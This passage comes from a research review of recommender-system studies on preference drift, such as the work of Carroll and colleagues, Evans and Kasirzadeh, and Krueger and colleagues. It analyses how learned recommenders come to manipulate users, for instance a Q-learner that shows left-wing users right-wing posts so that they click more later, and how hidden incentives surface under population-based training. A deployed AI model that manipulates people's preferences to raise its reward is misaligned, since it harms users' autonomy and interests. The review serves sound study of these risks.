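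When the opinions started at 50% each, personalization left the overall shares unchanged. But it sorted users into neighbourhoods that mostly shared one opinion in networks where a user's friends tend to be friends with one another, a division that the overall shares don't show. The neighbourhoods also protected minority opinions. A minority opinion fell from 20% to 9% in these networks, compared with 6% in a random network where users have similar numbers of friends.

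Shared content had a much stronger effect than personalization. When the platform replaced 10% of the posts in every timeline with posts for A, almost everyone held A after 500 steps, even if only 20% had held it at the start. When it replaced only 5%, personalization slowed the change, particularly in networks with close-knit neighbourhoods.

### The studies side by side

The table includes Dean and Morgenstern's model for comparison.

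| Study | Update rule for users | Recommender | Measure | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | None, tastes are fixed | Four algorithms that retrain on all users | Overlap in consumption between users | More alike |
| Mansoury and colleagues | None, only records change | Three algorithms that retrain on all users | Gap between men's and women's genre profiles | More alike |
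| Noordeh and colleagues | None, users rate as predicted | Matrix factorization | Variety within a user's recommendations | Narrower |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) | Habits follow past purchases and popularity | Several algorithms that retrain monthly | Overlap in purchases between users | From 33% less to 110% more alike |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) | Habits follow past consumption and popularity | Eight algorithms that retrain monthly | Overlap in consumption between users | More alike on Amazon, little change on Last.fm |
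| Hązła and colleagues | Toward liked content, away from disliked content | None, everyone sees the same random content | Angle between users' preferences | Two opposite poles |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Toward liked content, away from disliked content | Greedy, separate for each user | Where each user's preferences settle | Alike within groups, divided between them |
| Davidson and Ye | Toward the content, with a pull back to the initial opinion | Softmax, partly shared | Spread of opinions | More divided if mostly personal, more alike if mostly shared |
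| Perra and Rocha | Copies an opinion from the timeline | Puts agreeing posts first | Overall shares and friends' opinions | Smaller minority, more like-minded neighbourhoods |

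## How much more do preferences move when the recommender plans ahead?

Researchers need to give a myopic recommender and a planner the same users, content and training to measure the effect of planning. The two oracles compared earlier had different information, so comparing them does not isolate that effect. Carroll and colleagues kept users, content and training the same in their 2022 paper, and the planner shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the myopic recommender, but further. In other models, planning adds almost no drift or even reduces it.

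### One group of users, two recommenders

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, preferences and items are angles on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's current preferences, so it is at most 1 per step, or 10 over a ten-step run. Users start with preferences around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

A slate is a mix of content centred on some angle, and the recommender chooses among six such mixes, spaced around the circle. The user then picks item $x$ from slate $s$ with probability

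$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta(u)\, x^\top u}$$

where $u$ is the user's preference vector, $s(x)$ is the item's share of the slate and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks items they like. Carroll and colleagues let $\beta$ depend on the user's preferences. It has one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. If a slate held every kind of content in equal amounts, a user at 80 degrees would get an average engagement of about 0.45 per step and a user at 270 degrees about 0.86, simply because the user at 270 degrees chooses more predictably.

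The update rule comes from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. Users expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such a feed would satisfy. They weight enjoyment under their current preferences at 90% and enjoyment under the new ones at 10%. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences by showing them a feed that is convenient to like.

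Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the discount factor to 0 for the myopic recommender and 0.99 for the planner. Both received the same estimates of the user's preferences, so the planner had no information advantage.

The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. Each row gives three totals for the same consumed items, valued by the preferences users had when they picked them, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under random slates.

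| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural-drift preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with drift penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planner with drift penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the planner got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, but the items it recommended would have been worth nothing overall to users with their initial preferences. The paper's charts show that the planner gathered users in one region of the circle, and that the myopic recommender did so to a much lesser degree. With random slates, users drifted toward the attractor at 80 degrees, while both recommenders pushed them toward the one at 270 degrees.

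### How far did the users move?

The paper measures drift as the gap between the items' value under current preferences and their value under natural-drift preferences. This gap is 3.70 for the myopic recommender and 8.58 for the planner, or 2.3 times as large. With initial preferences as the baseline, the gaps are 3.72 and 7.57. These figures don't measure how far the preferences themselves moved.

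But the gap between what users' choices are worth under current and initial preferences also depends on how predictably they choose. Suppose two users both move from 130 to 270 degrees. If one always picks items at 270 degrees, each item is worth 1.00 under current preferences and −0.77 under initial ones, a gap of 1.77. If the other picks items at 210 and 330 degrees equally often, the average values are 0.50 and −0.38, a gap of 0.88. The planner moves users to the region where choices are most predictable, so the measure exaggerates how much further they move than under a myopic recommender.

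A rough correction is to divide the value under initial preferences by the engagement. If users' choices scatter evenly around their current preferences, this ratio is an average cosine of the angle their preferences have moved. The ratio is 0.35 for the myopic recommender, or about 70 degrees, and −0.01 for the planner, or about 91 degrees. Using natural-drift preferences instead of initial ones gives 69 and 98 degrees. By this estimate, the planner's users were 30% to 40% further away over the whole run, rather than more than twice as far. The estimate is only a guide, because the slates pull choices to one side.

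Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that lacked exact knowledge of how preferences change. They trained it on users simulated by a neural network, which had learned from 7,500 logged runs. On the original users, this planner's engagement was lower, at 6.40, but the gaps were about the same as before, at 7.64 from initial preferences and 8.23 from natural drift.

### A drift penalty that raised engagement

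The drift penalty rewards a recommender for choosing items that users would also have valued under their initial and natural-drift preferences. It cut the planner's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the value of the planner's items under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

For the myopic recommender, however, the penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This can happen even though the penalty adds a competing goal, because a myopic recommender maximizes engagement at each step separately, which doesn't necessarily maximize the total over ten steps. The penalty changes the slates, which changes how users' preferences shift, and in this case they shifted in a way that produced more engagement. The paper calls the behaviour of the penalized myopic recommender "somewhat arbitrary". The standard errors are all below 0.1, so the increase is too large to come from chance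 differences between simulated users, but those errors don't cover differences between training runs.

### Planning had something to gain

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setting where a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. Their simulated users start far from the most profitable region, can reach it within ten steps, and change in response to the feed. If the users had started at 270 degrees, the planner would have had little incentive to move them. The experiment therefore shows that planning can add drift, but does not measure how often it would.

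A theorem in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a more general condition for a user with two possible sets of preferences, where the recommender can cause a permanent switch from one to the other and nothing is random. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, every optimal plan causes the switch once the horizon is long enough. Even a tiny advantage is enough. For example, if changing the user loses five clicks and then brings in 0.1 extra clicks per step, the recommender makes up the loss after 50 steps.

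The theorem compares the planner with a recommender that does nothing, so it doesn't show that the planner causes more drift than a myopic recommender does. That conclusion would also require that the myopic recommender not reach the profitable preferences by itself, but it did reach them in Dean and Morgenstern's model and in the two-item example with swapped growth rates.

### When both recommenders end in the same place

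*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compared a greedy recommender with a planner and found almost the same shift in opinions. The recommender shows every user the same position on one issue, a number between 0 and 1. Users' opinions respond to this position, to other users and to their own initial opinions. Engagement is higher when the sum of squared distances between the position and users' opinions is smaller.

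The greedy recommender always shows the current average opinion. The planner uses model predictive control, which means it works out the best plan for the next 50 steps, takes the first step and plans again. It has exact information about who influences whom and how strongly each user holds on to their initial opinion.

In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the planner always did slightly better than the greedy recommender. It also shifted opinions slightly further from where they would have settled without any recommender. In the networks with the fewest connections, the average shift was 0.5%, and the largest was 92.5% under the planner and 91.6% under the greedy recommender. These shifts are percentages of the user's own opinion, so a small move from 0.020 to 0.038 counts as 90%.

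The two recommenders lead to the same long-run opinions if

$$\sum_i (C_i - \bar C)(x_i - \bar x) = 0$$

where $x_i$ is user $i$'s long-run opinion under the greedy recommender, $C_i$ is how much that opinion changes when the recommended position changes by 1, and the bars denote averages. In other words, how easily users are swayed must be uncorrelated with what they think. This condition follows from the paper's proof. The theorem itself states a different one, which can hold only if every user whom the recommender influences starts with an opinion of exactly 0.

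When there is a correlation, the planner does better by moving easily swayed users toward users who are hard to sway. Sprenger and colleagues show this with five moderate users and one radical, whose opinion is fixed at 0 and whom the others ignore. Both recommenders pull the moderates toward the radical, because a single position has to appeal to everyone. The planner shifts opinions 24.9% more on average than the myopic recommender and reduces the long-run mismatch between position and opinions by 57%.

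A simplified version shows why. Suppose the moderates all start at 0.70, and at each step their new opinion is 76% their current one, 19% the recommended position and 5% their initial opinion. The greedy recommender shows the average of all six opinions, which the radical pulls below 0.70. This lowers the moderates' opinions, which lowers the average again, until they settle at 0.43. The best fixed position is 0.12, which brings the moderates down to 0.24. The planner recommends a position the moderates initially dislike because their opinions will move toward it, while the radical's opinion never changes.

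Sprenger and colleagues think a real recommender probably couldn't achieve these gains, because it would be hard to infer how stubborn the radical is.

### When extreme opinions earn more

Both recommenders in that study keep long-run opinions within the range of the initial ones because engagement depends only on how close the position is to users' opinions. Planning can have larger effects if engagement grows with opinion strength. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, measure engagement as the product of opinion and recommendation, so doubling both quadruples it. Their planner has an infinite horizon, and opinions in the model have no upper limit.

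To prevent runaway opinions, the planner also pays a penalty for strong recommendations, for extreme opinions and for moving opinions away from where they would settle without it. For one user and one topic, the paper's condition for a stable outcome reduces to

$$w^2 < 4qr$$

where $w$ is the weight on engagement, $r$ the weight on the strength of recommendations and $q$ the combined weight on extreme and displaced opinions. If $q$ and $r$ are both 1, any engagement weight below 2 is safe. With too much weight on engagement, opinions can grow without bound, or there may be no best plan at all because a more extreme one always scores higher.

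Mariano and Frasca (2026) show in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* that, when the penalties are strong enough, the planning problem splits into finding the best resting point for everyone's opinions and then steering opinions toward it. The planner may therefore still move opinions, but only toward that point. Neither paper's guarantee depends on shortening the planning horizon.

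### Gains from planning without changing anyone's tastes

A planner can also outperform a myopic recommender when preferences are fixed. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave the first time they dislike a recommendation. One type likes category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79, and the other likes A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.81.

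The myopic recommender always shows B, because 80% of users like it on average, compared with 52.5% for A. It gets an average of about 4.0 likes per user before they leave. The planner always shows A, which drives away most of the second type immediately, but the first type stays so long that the average rises to about 9.6 likes. After two recommendations, 99% of the remaining users are the first type, so the planner has changed the mix of users without changing anyone's tastes.

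The comparison by Ie and colleagues also shows a gain that need not come from drift. Their simulated users have limited time, and good items use up less of it. Over 5,000 simulated users, the best planner got 5% more engagement than the myopic recommender. It recommended much higher-quality items, which made sessions longer.

Users' interests change in this simulation, and a planner could benefit by nudging them toward topics with better items. But Ie and colleagues report engagement and quality, not how far interests moved. The direction of the drift is also unclear, because the text describes a slight bias toward increasing the user's interest in a topic after each item, while the printed formula lowers it on average.

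### When foresight reduces drift

Some changes in users increase clicks now but reduce them later. A myopic recommender causes these changes because it ignores the later loss, while a planner has a reason to avoid them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned and less responsive to later recommendations. Suppose each use of clickbait gains 0.2 clicks immediately and loses 0.1 clicks at every later step. A planner with a discount factor above 2/3 would then avoid it. The paper mentions that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

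This example concerns trust, but the same reasoning applies when users tire of things they like. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models a listener whose enjoyment of a song falls with each play and recovers while other songs are playing. Suppose the listener's favourite song is worth 1.75 when fresh, another song is worth 1.00, and half of the accumulated boredom carries over to the next step. Over three plays, a greedy recommender plays the favourite twice, for 1.75 and 1.25. Both songs are then worth 1.00, so the total is 4.00 whichever it plays third. A planner plays the favourite, the other song and the favourite again, for 1.75 + 1.00 + 1.50 = 4.25. Before the third play, the listener's liking for the favourite is 1.50 under the planner and 1.00 under the greedy recommender.

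If all songs are equally good and equally tiring, the greedy recommender rotates through them. Liu and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any horizon, so planning ahead has no advantage. But boredom is temporary, so we can learn little from this model about lasting preference drift.

A planner may also benefit from keeping a user's tastes broad if it can't predict which content will be profitable. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a recommender that offers a menu of items to a user whose preferences depend on their past choices. The reward for each item can change at any time, for example if advertisers decide to pay less for content that draws users down a "rabbit hole".

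Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm, even one that fully knows how preferences change, can reliably keep up with the mix of choices that would be best for a user with evenly spread past choices. In their counterexample, pursuing that mix shifts the user's preferences so that only worse rewards are available. No algorithm can reliably keep up with the best fixed mix of menus either, because earning its later rewards can require an early commitment that the recommender can't undo. They argue that varied recommendations make the problem easier because they keep the user from forming habits that may be hard to reverse.

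The strength of this reason depends on the user's memory. Suppose 90% of a user's last 1,000 choices were horror films. If every past choice counts equally, the user would have to choose something else 800 times in a row before horror's share fell to half. If each choice instead loses 1% of its weight at every step, 59 such choices would be enough.

Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, show that a recommender has more control over users who forget. If preferences also tend to grow with familiarity, their algorithm's average reward approaches that of the best fixed mix among almost all possible mixes of items. With such users, a planner has less reason to keep tastes broad, because it can steer them toward whatever earns the most reward now and steer them back later.

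## Does a planning recommender learn to change users in order to please them later?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the way to maximize clicks is to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. His later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says that content-selection algorithms learn to manipulate people this way "in pursuit of their long-term objective".

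Making users more predictable doesn't by itself increase clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. It helps the recommender only if it can show them something they are very likely to click. For example, by showing only left-wing posts, it can get more clicks from a user who clicks on 75% of those posts and nothing else than it can get from a user who clicks on 40% of all posts. The claim also requires an algorithm that gives weight to later clicks. According to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), most work on deep-learning recommenders still optimizes each recommendation myopically.

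In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) formally defined the claim and tested it in a simulation. They published a revised version as Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023).

### When is tampering learnable, and when is it exploited?

In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends on preferences that the records don't contain.

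Evans and Kasirzadeh draw these dependencies as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. One path leads from a recommendation to the user's preferences, then to later clicks, and then to the recommender's reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if such a path exists and the recommender can raise its expected reward by moving preferences in some direction.

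A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable without being exploited, for example if training stops before the recommender learns the strategy.

A myopic objective does not reward changing users' preferences, because the change affects only later clicks, which the objective does not count. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that repeated retraining and tuning might favour manipulative strategies even without reinforcement learning.

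The second definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. A planner that avoids clickbait because it would disillusion users behaves differently from one trained on users who can't change, so it counts as exploiting tampering. Even a myopic recommender can meet the definition. Suppose it has shown several right-wing posts to a user who may be left-wing or centrist. If those posts strengthen the tastes of left-wing users, a left-wing post is now more likely to succeed than it would have been otherwise, and the recommender may choose it over a centrist one without planning ahead.

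### Thirty political posts

In the simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user's preferences are three click probabilities, one for each kind of source. There are five types of user.

| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
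| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Preferences change only by a backfire rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by between 1% and 10% of its current value, or 5.5% on average. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Centrists' preferences don't change. Evans and Kasirzadeh cap the click probabilities at 0.75 because they consider it unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side. The formula in their appendix caps them at 1.0, but the difference hardly matters in a session this short.

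The recommender isn't told which type of user it has. It receives six counts, the number of posts shown and clicked for each source. There are about 1.9 million possible combinations, and for each one it keeps an estimate $Q$ of the clicks still to come after each choice of source. This method is called tabular Q-learning. After each post it updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

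where $s$ and $s'$ are the counts before and after the post, $a$ is the source, $r$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999, so a click 29 posts later still has 97% of the weight of an immediate one. Industrial systems use neural networks instead of a table. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the table because a network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more.

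Evans and Kasirzadeh then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 sessions with each type of user. It showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts in roughly the first quarter of the session, which let it infer their side. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely click on these. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Evans and Kasirzadeh retrained the recommender several times and got the same result with small variations.

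The recommender didn't show the centrist user a phase of unappealing posts. This is the study's closest thing to a control, because Evans and Kasirzadeh infer exploitation from the strategy the recommender learned, without comparing it to a second recommender trained without the backfire rule.

The strategy also appeared with four types of user that were not in the training population, including an "extremely left" one with probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. This is not very surprising, because the recommender responds only to the six counts, and the new left-wing and right-wing users produce much the same counts as the old ones.

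### How much does tampering earn?

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The two policies earned similar rewards. A simplified calculation for the strong-left user suggests why.

| Schedule | Expected clicks | Final chance of clicking a left-wing post |
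|---|---|---|
| 8 posts to identify the user, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 | 0.40 |
| 8 posts to identify the user, 7 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.4 | 0.58 |
| 10 random posts, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 | 0.48 |
| 30 random posts | 7.2 | 0.67 |

The first two rows assume that half of the identifying posts are centrist and half left-wing. Adding seven right-wing posts loses about 2.1 clicks but later gains about 2.7, so tampering yields a net gain of 0.6 clicks, or 6%. Seven is also the best number of right-wing posts to show at that stage, which fits the length of the phase that the recommender learned.

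The third row shows the baseline, assuming it always identifies the right source. Its random phase includes about three right-wing posts, so it benefits from the backfire rule by accident. The baseline is also not a trained myopic recommender. Under the backfire rule, a myopic recommender that had identified a left-wing user would show only left-wing posts and cause no further drift. A matched comparison like the one by Carroll and colleagues would have isolated the effect of planning.

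The last row shows that "polarise" needs qualifying. Random posts include about ten right-wing ones, so they leave this user more partisan than the planner does. If random posts stand in for natural drift, the planner polarises the user less than natural drift would. The planner is distinctive in showing the opposing posts early, when it can still benefit from their effect.

Evans and Kasirzadeh consider the similar rewards a further cause for concern, since training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy even though others earned about as much. But the result also weakens a conclusion of the 2021 version, that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or "almost certainly commercially unviable", because in this simulation the platform would lose very little reward by giving up tampering. In the milder 2023 version, they urge caution until someone finds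 viable designs that protect against tampering.

Showing the strong-left user only left-wing posts would forgo more clicks in longer sessions. Over 1,000 posts, it would get 400 clicks, while showing about 16 right-wing posts first would raise the click probability to the cap and get about 740. No study of a real planner has reported a gain like this. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports significant improvements in a live test on a recommender with about a billion users, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the live effects of reinforcement learning at YouTube below 1% of watch time. The YouTube tests compared each new version with one that already used reinforcement learning, or added a single component, so they don't measure the full effect of planning.

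### Do people become more partisan when they see the other side?

The strategy works only because of the backfire rule, which comes from a field experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans and offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side.

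Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who could answer every question about the messages. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues warn against assuming that opposing views increase polarization in all settings, and couldn't identify what caused the effect among Republicans.

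The simulated rule goes well beyond the findings of the Twitter experiment. It applies equally to both sides, and it raises the user's click probability by 45% after seven posts, whereas the Twitter accounts sent about 700 messages. The experiment also measured opinions on policy, not clicks on friendly content. Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their rule is a significant simplification, and say that they wanted an effect that a recommender could exploit, not an accurate model of polarization.

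Other experiments, including those by Guess and Coppock described earlier, have mostly not found backfire, possibly because the issues didn't matter enough to the participants. To test this, Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which issues were most important to them and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against their positions. The preprint reports no evidence of polarization in three studies. Wippell's summary of the published article, in *What Drives Polarization*, adds that how people argue matters as well as the subject, so some kinds of opposing content may be more likely to harden opinions than others.

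Longer exposure to real news has not produced much backfire either. *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022) found little evidence of it among liberals paid to read sites such as Breitbart and conservatives paid to read sites such as Mother Jones. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied 763 Fox News viewers and paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week in September 2020, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, PoliSciData's summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 article, reports that the viewers learned from the coverage and became more moderate. Conversations with AI point the same way. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that these conversations reduced people's confidence in their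 beliefs for up to 21 days.

If opposing content moderates people, a planner gains nothing by showing it to them before posts that match their usual tastes. If it instead strengthens their existing views, even a weak effect might be enough to make this strategy worthwhile. With 22 posts left in the simulated session, showing the strong-left user a right-wing post gains clicks only if it raises their click probability on later posts by more than about 3.6%. With 1,000 posts left, the threshold is below 0.1%, provided the effect lasts. A planner could also change users by other means, such as showing them more of what they already like.

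### Deep reinforcement learning

The 2023 version of the paper calls for a replication with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Sparr (2022) had already tried something similar in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by the 2021 version. But Sparr also changed the simulated users, so the thesis isn't a direct replication.

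Each user has a political belief between −1 and 1, and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right. Content close to the user's belief attracts them, while very distant content repels them. Users who see too much content they don't want to click may leave. Sparr trained three networks with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 users. The test also included a random recommender and a baseline that explores for 25 posts and then shows the most-clicked category.

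| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Baseline | 61% | 20% |
| Network rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Network rewarded only for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Network rewarded only for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The network rewarded for all clicks did not learn to radicalize users. On average, it recommended no far-left or far-right content, even to users with extreme beliefs. It did cluster users' beliefs around two peaks, at about −0.5 and 0.25, which increased the average distance between users but left fewer with extreme views.

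By contrast, the network rewarded only for extreme clicks first showed moderate users content that suited them, which made those users easier to influence in this model, and then showed them more extreme content. Most users ended up near −0.8 or 0.8, although about half of those who started in the centre left the platform.

Sparr's result probably differs from Evans and Kasirzadeh's more because of the simulated users than because of the algorithm. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's belief, so extreme users are no more likely than moderate users to click on a well-matched post. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's model, polarization directly raises the chance of a click, which builds in Russell's premise that extreme users are more profitable. Sparr's network may also have missed a better strategy, since it got no more clicks than the baseline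 and trained for 150,000 iterations, compared with a million for the other two.

Deep reinforcement learning can find strategies that work by changing users, as it did in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) also uses it to steer simulated opinions, but the manipulation is deliberate because the system is rewarded for bringing opinions close to a chosen target. In *Lifting the Veil* (2023), a deep Q-network earned more reward than a myopic one with simulated users whose interests shift. As in the simulation by Ie and colleagues, that gain does not necessarily come from changing users.

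## Can a recommender trained to be myopic behave as if it planned?

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training a recommender only on the next click prevents it from acting like a planner that changes users first and benefits later. Some of their learners gave up reward at the current step to get more at the next one, even though their discount factor was zero.

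Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For a recommender, this includes preference drift and changes in the mix of users. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the collisions it predicts. The paper is concerned with recommenders that become more accurate by making their users easier to predict.

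An incentive for a behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is "revealed" if the training method would lead a learner with enough capacity and experience to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, if some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive them away. Training on the next click alone may hide this incentive, and a different training method may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which recommendations make people leave.

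### A game against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues built a small game to check whether a training method keeps such an incentive hidden. At each step the learner either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that action and the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0.0 |

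This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own last move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward at the current step, but cooperating adds 1.0 to the next reward. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Item B in the earlier two-item example had a similar trade-off, with slightly fewer clicks now and more later.

A myopic learner should defect, so a learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. The basic learner does not observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of cooperating. It learns by REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Defecting earns 0.5 more whatever the previous action was, so the updates lower $p$ on average, and these learners almost never failed the test.

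### What selection adds

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. It ranks learners only by their reward at the last step before selection.

With this addition, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives it more chances to spread.

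Learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so that the score covered a single reward. The reason is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action. If it cooperates with a steady probability $p$, its average reward is

$$\frac{p-1}{2}$$

which is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Each act of cooperation still costs 0.5. But a learner that usually cooperates has probably just done so, and the benefit of that earlier action shows up in the reward that decides its rank.

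The paper illustrates this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected at the previous step. Selection then replaces the original with a copy of that copy. The paper states that this cycle repeats, but under the game's rules both defectors earn −0.5 at the third step and rank below the cooperators, and selection has removed both after the fifth.

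An outer loop can also favour cooperation by adding up rewards over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over each interval. With this learner, cooperation emerged only when intervals were longer than one step. Over an interval of $T$ steps, constant cooperation gives up $T/2$ in reward and gains $T-1$ before the interval ends, so it increases the total reward if the interval has at least three steps.

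A second test used ordinary prediction instead of rewards. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but lowers the next one. Plain learners again passed, while learners under population-based training often failed.

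### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, the method that Evans and Kasirzadeh later used for their planner, can fail the game even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, the version in this test records the average reward each action has earned. It picks the action with the higher average, except for 10% of the time, when it picks at random. In three of the five runs in the paper's main text, the learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

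The averages are misleading because the learner's actions come in streaks. Suppose it cooperates 95% of the time in the first half of its history and defects 95% of the time in the second half.

| Period | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.050 | 0.450 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.950 | −0.450 |
| Whole history | −0.095 | −0.405 |

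Defecting is better by 0.5 in both periods but worse over the whole history, because most defections followed another defection. The learner compares only the totals in the last row, so it cooperates. REINFORCE avoids this error because it doesn't compare averages from different periods.

Q-learning doesn't settle on constant cooperation either. During a cooperative streak, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly, earning −0.5 each time, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating. In the failed runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. The learner's overall reward would then also average about −0.07, for which the formula above gives $p = 0.86$, matching the observed rate of cooperation.

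Bell and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for settings in which rewards depend on the learner's own policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes it as showing that methods that learn the values of actions may fail to converge to the best policy and can't converge to any "non-ratifiable" policy. A policy is non-ratifiable, roughly, if another action would look better once the learner had adopted it, as is true of constant cooperation here.

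Q-learning failed in 10 of the full set of 30 runs, a lower rate than three runs out of five would suggest. Krueger and colleagues also started every run in a way that favoured cooperation, as if the learner had just cooperated and remembered one defection that earned −0.5. Without a start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting. But when they extended the experiment from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, some learners still cooperated.

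### A news site with changing readers

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the more loyal a type is, the more often it visits. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will pick, and it puts one article in the top position. If the user is of type $x$ and the top article is of type $a$, the user type's loyalty $g$ and interests $W$ then change:

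$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,a}, \qquad W_{x,a} \leftarrow W_{x,a} + 0.003$$

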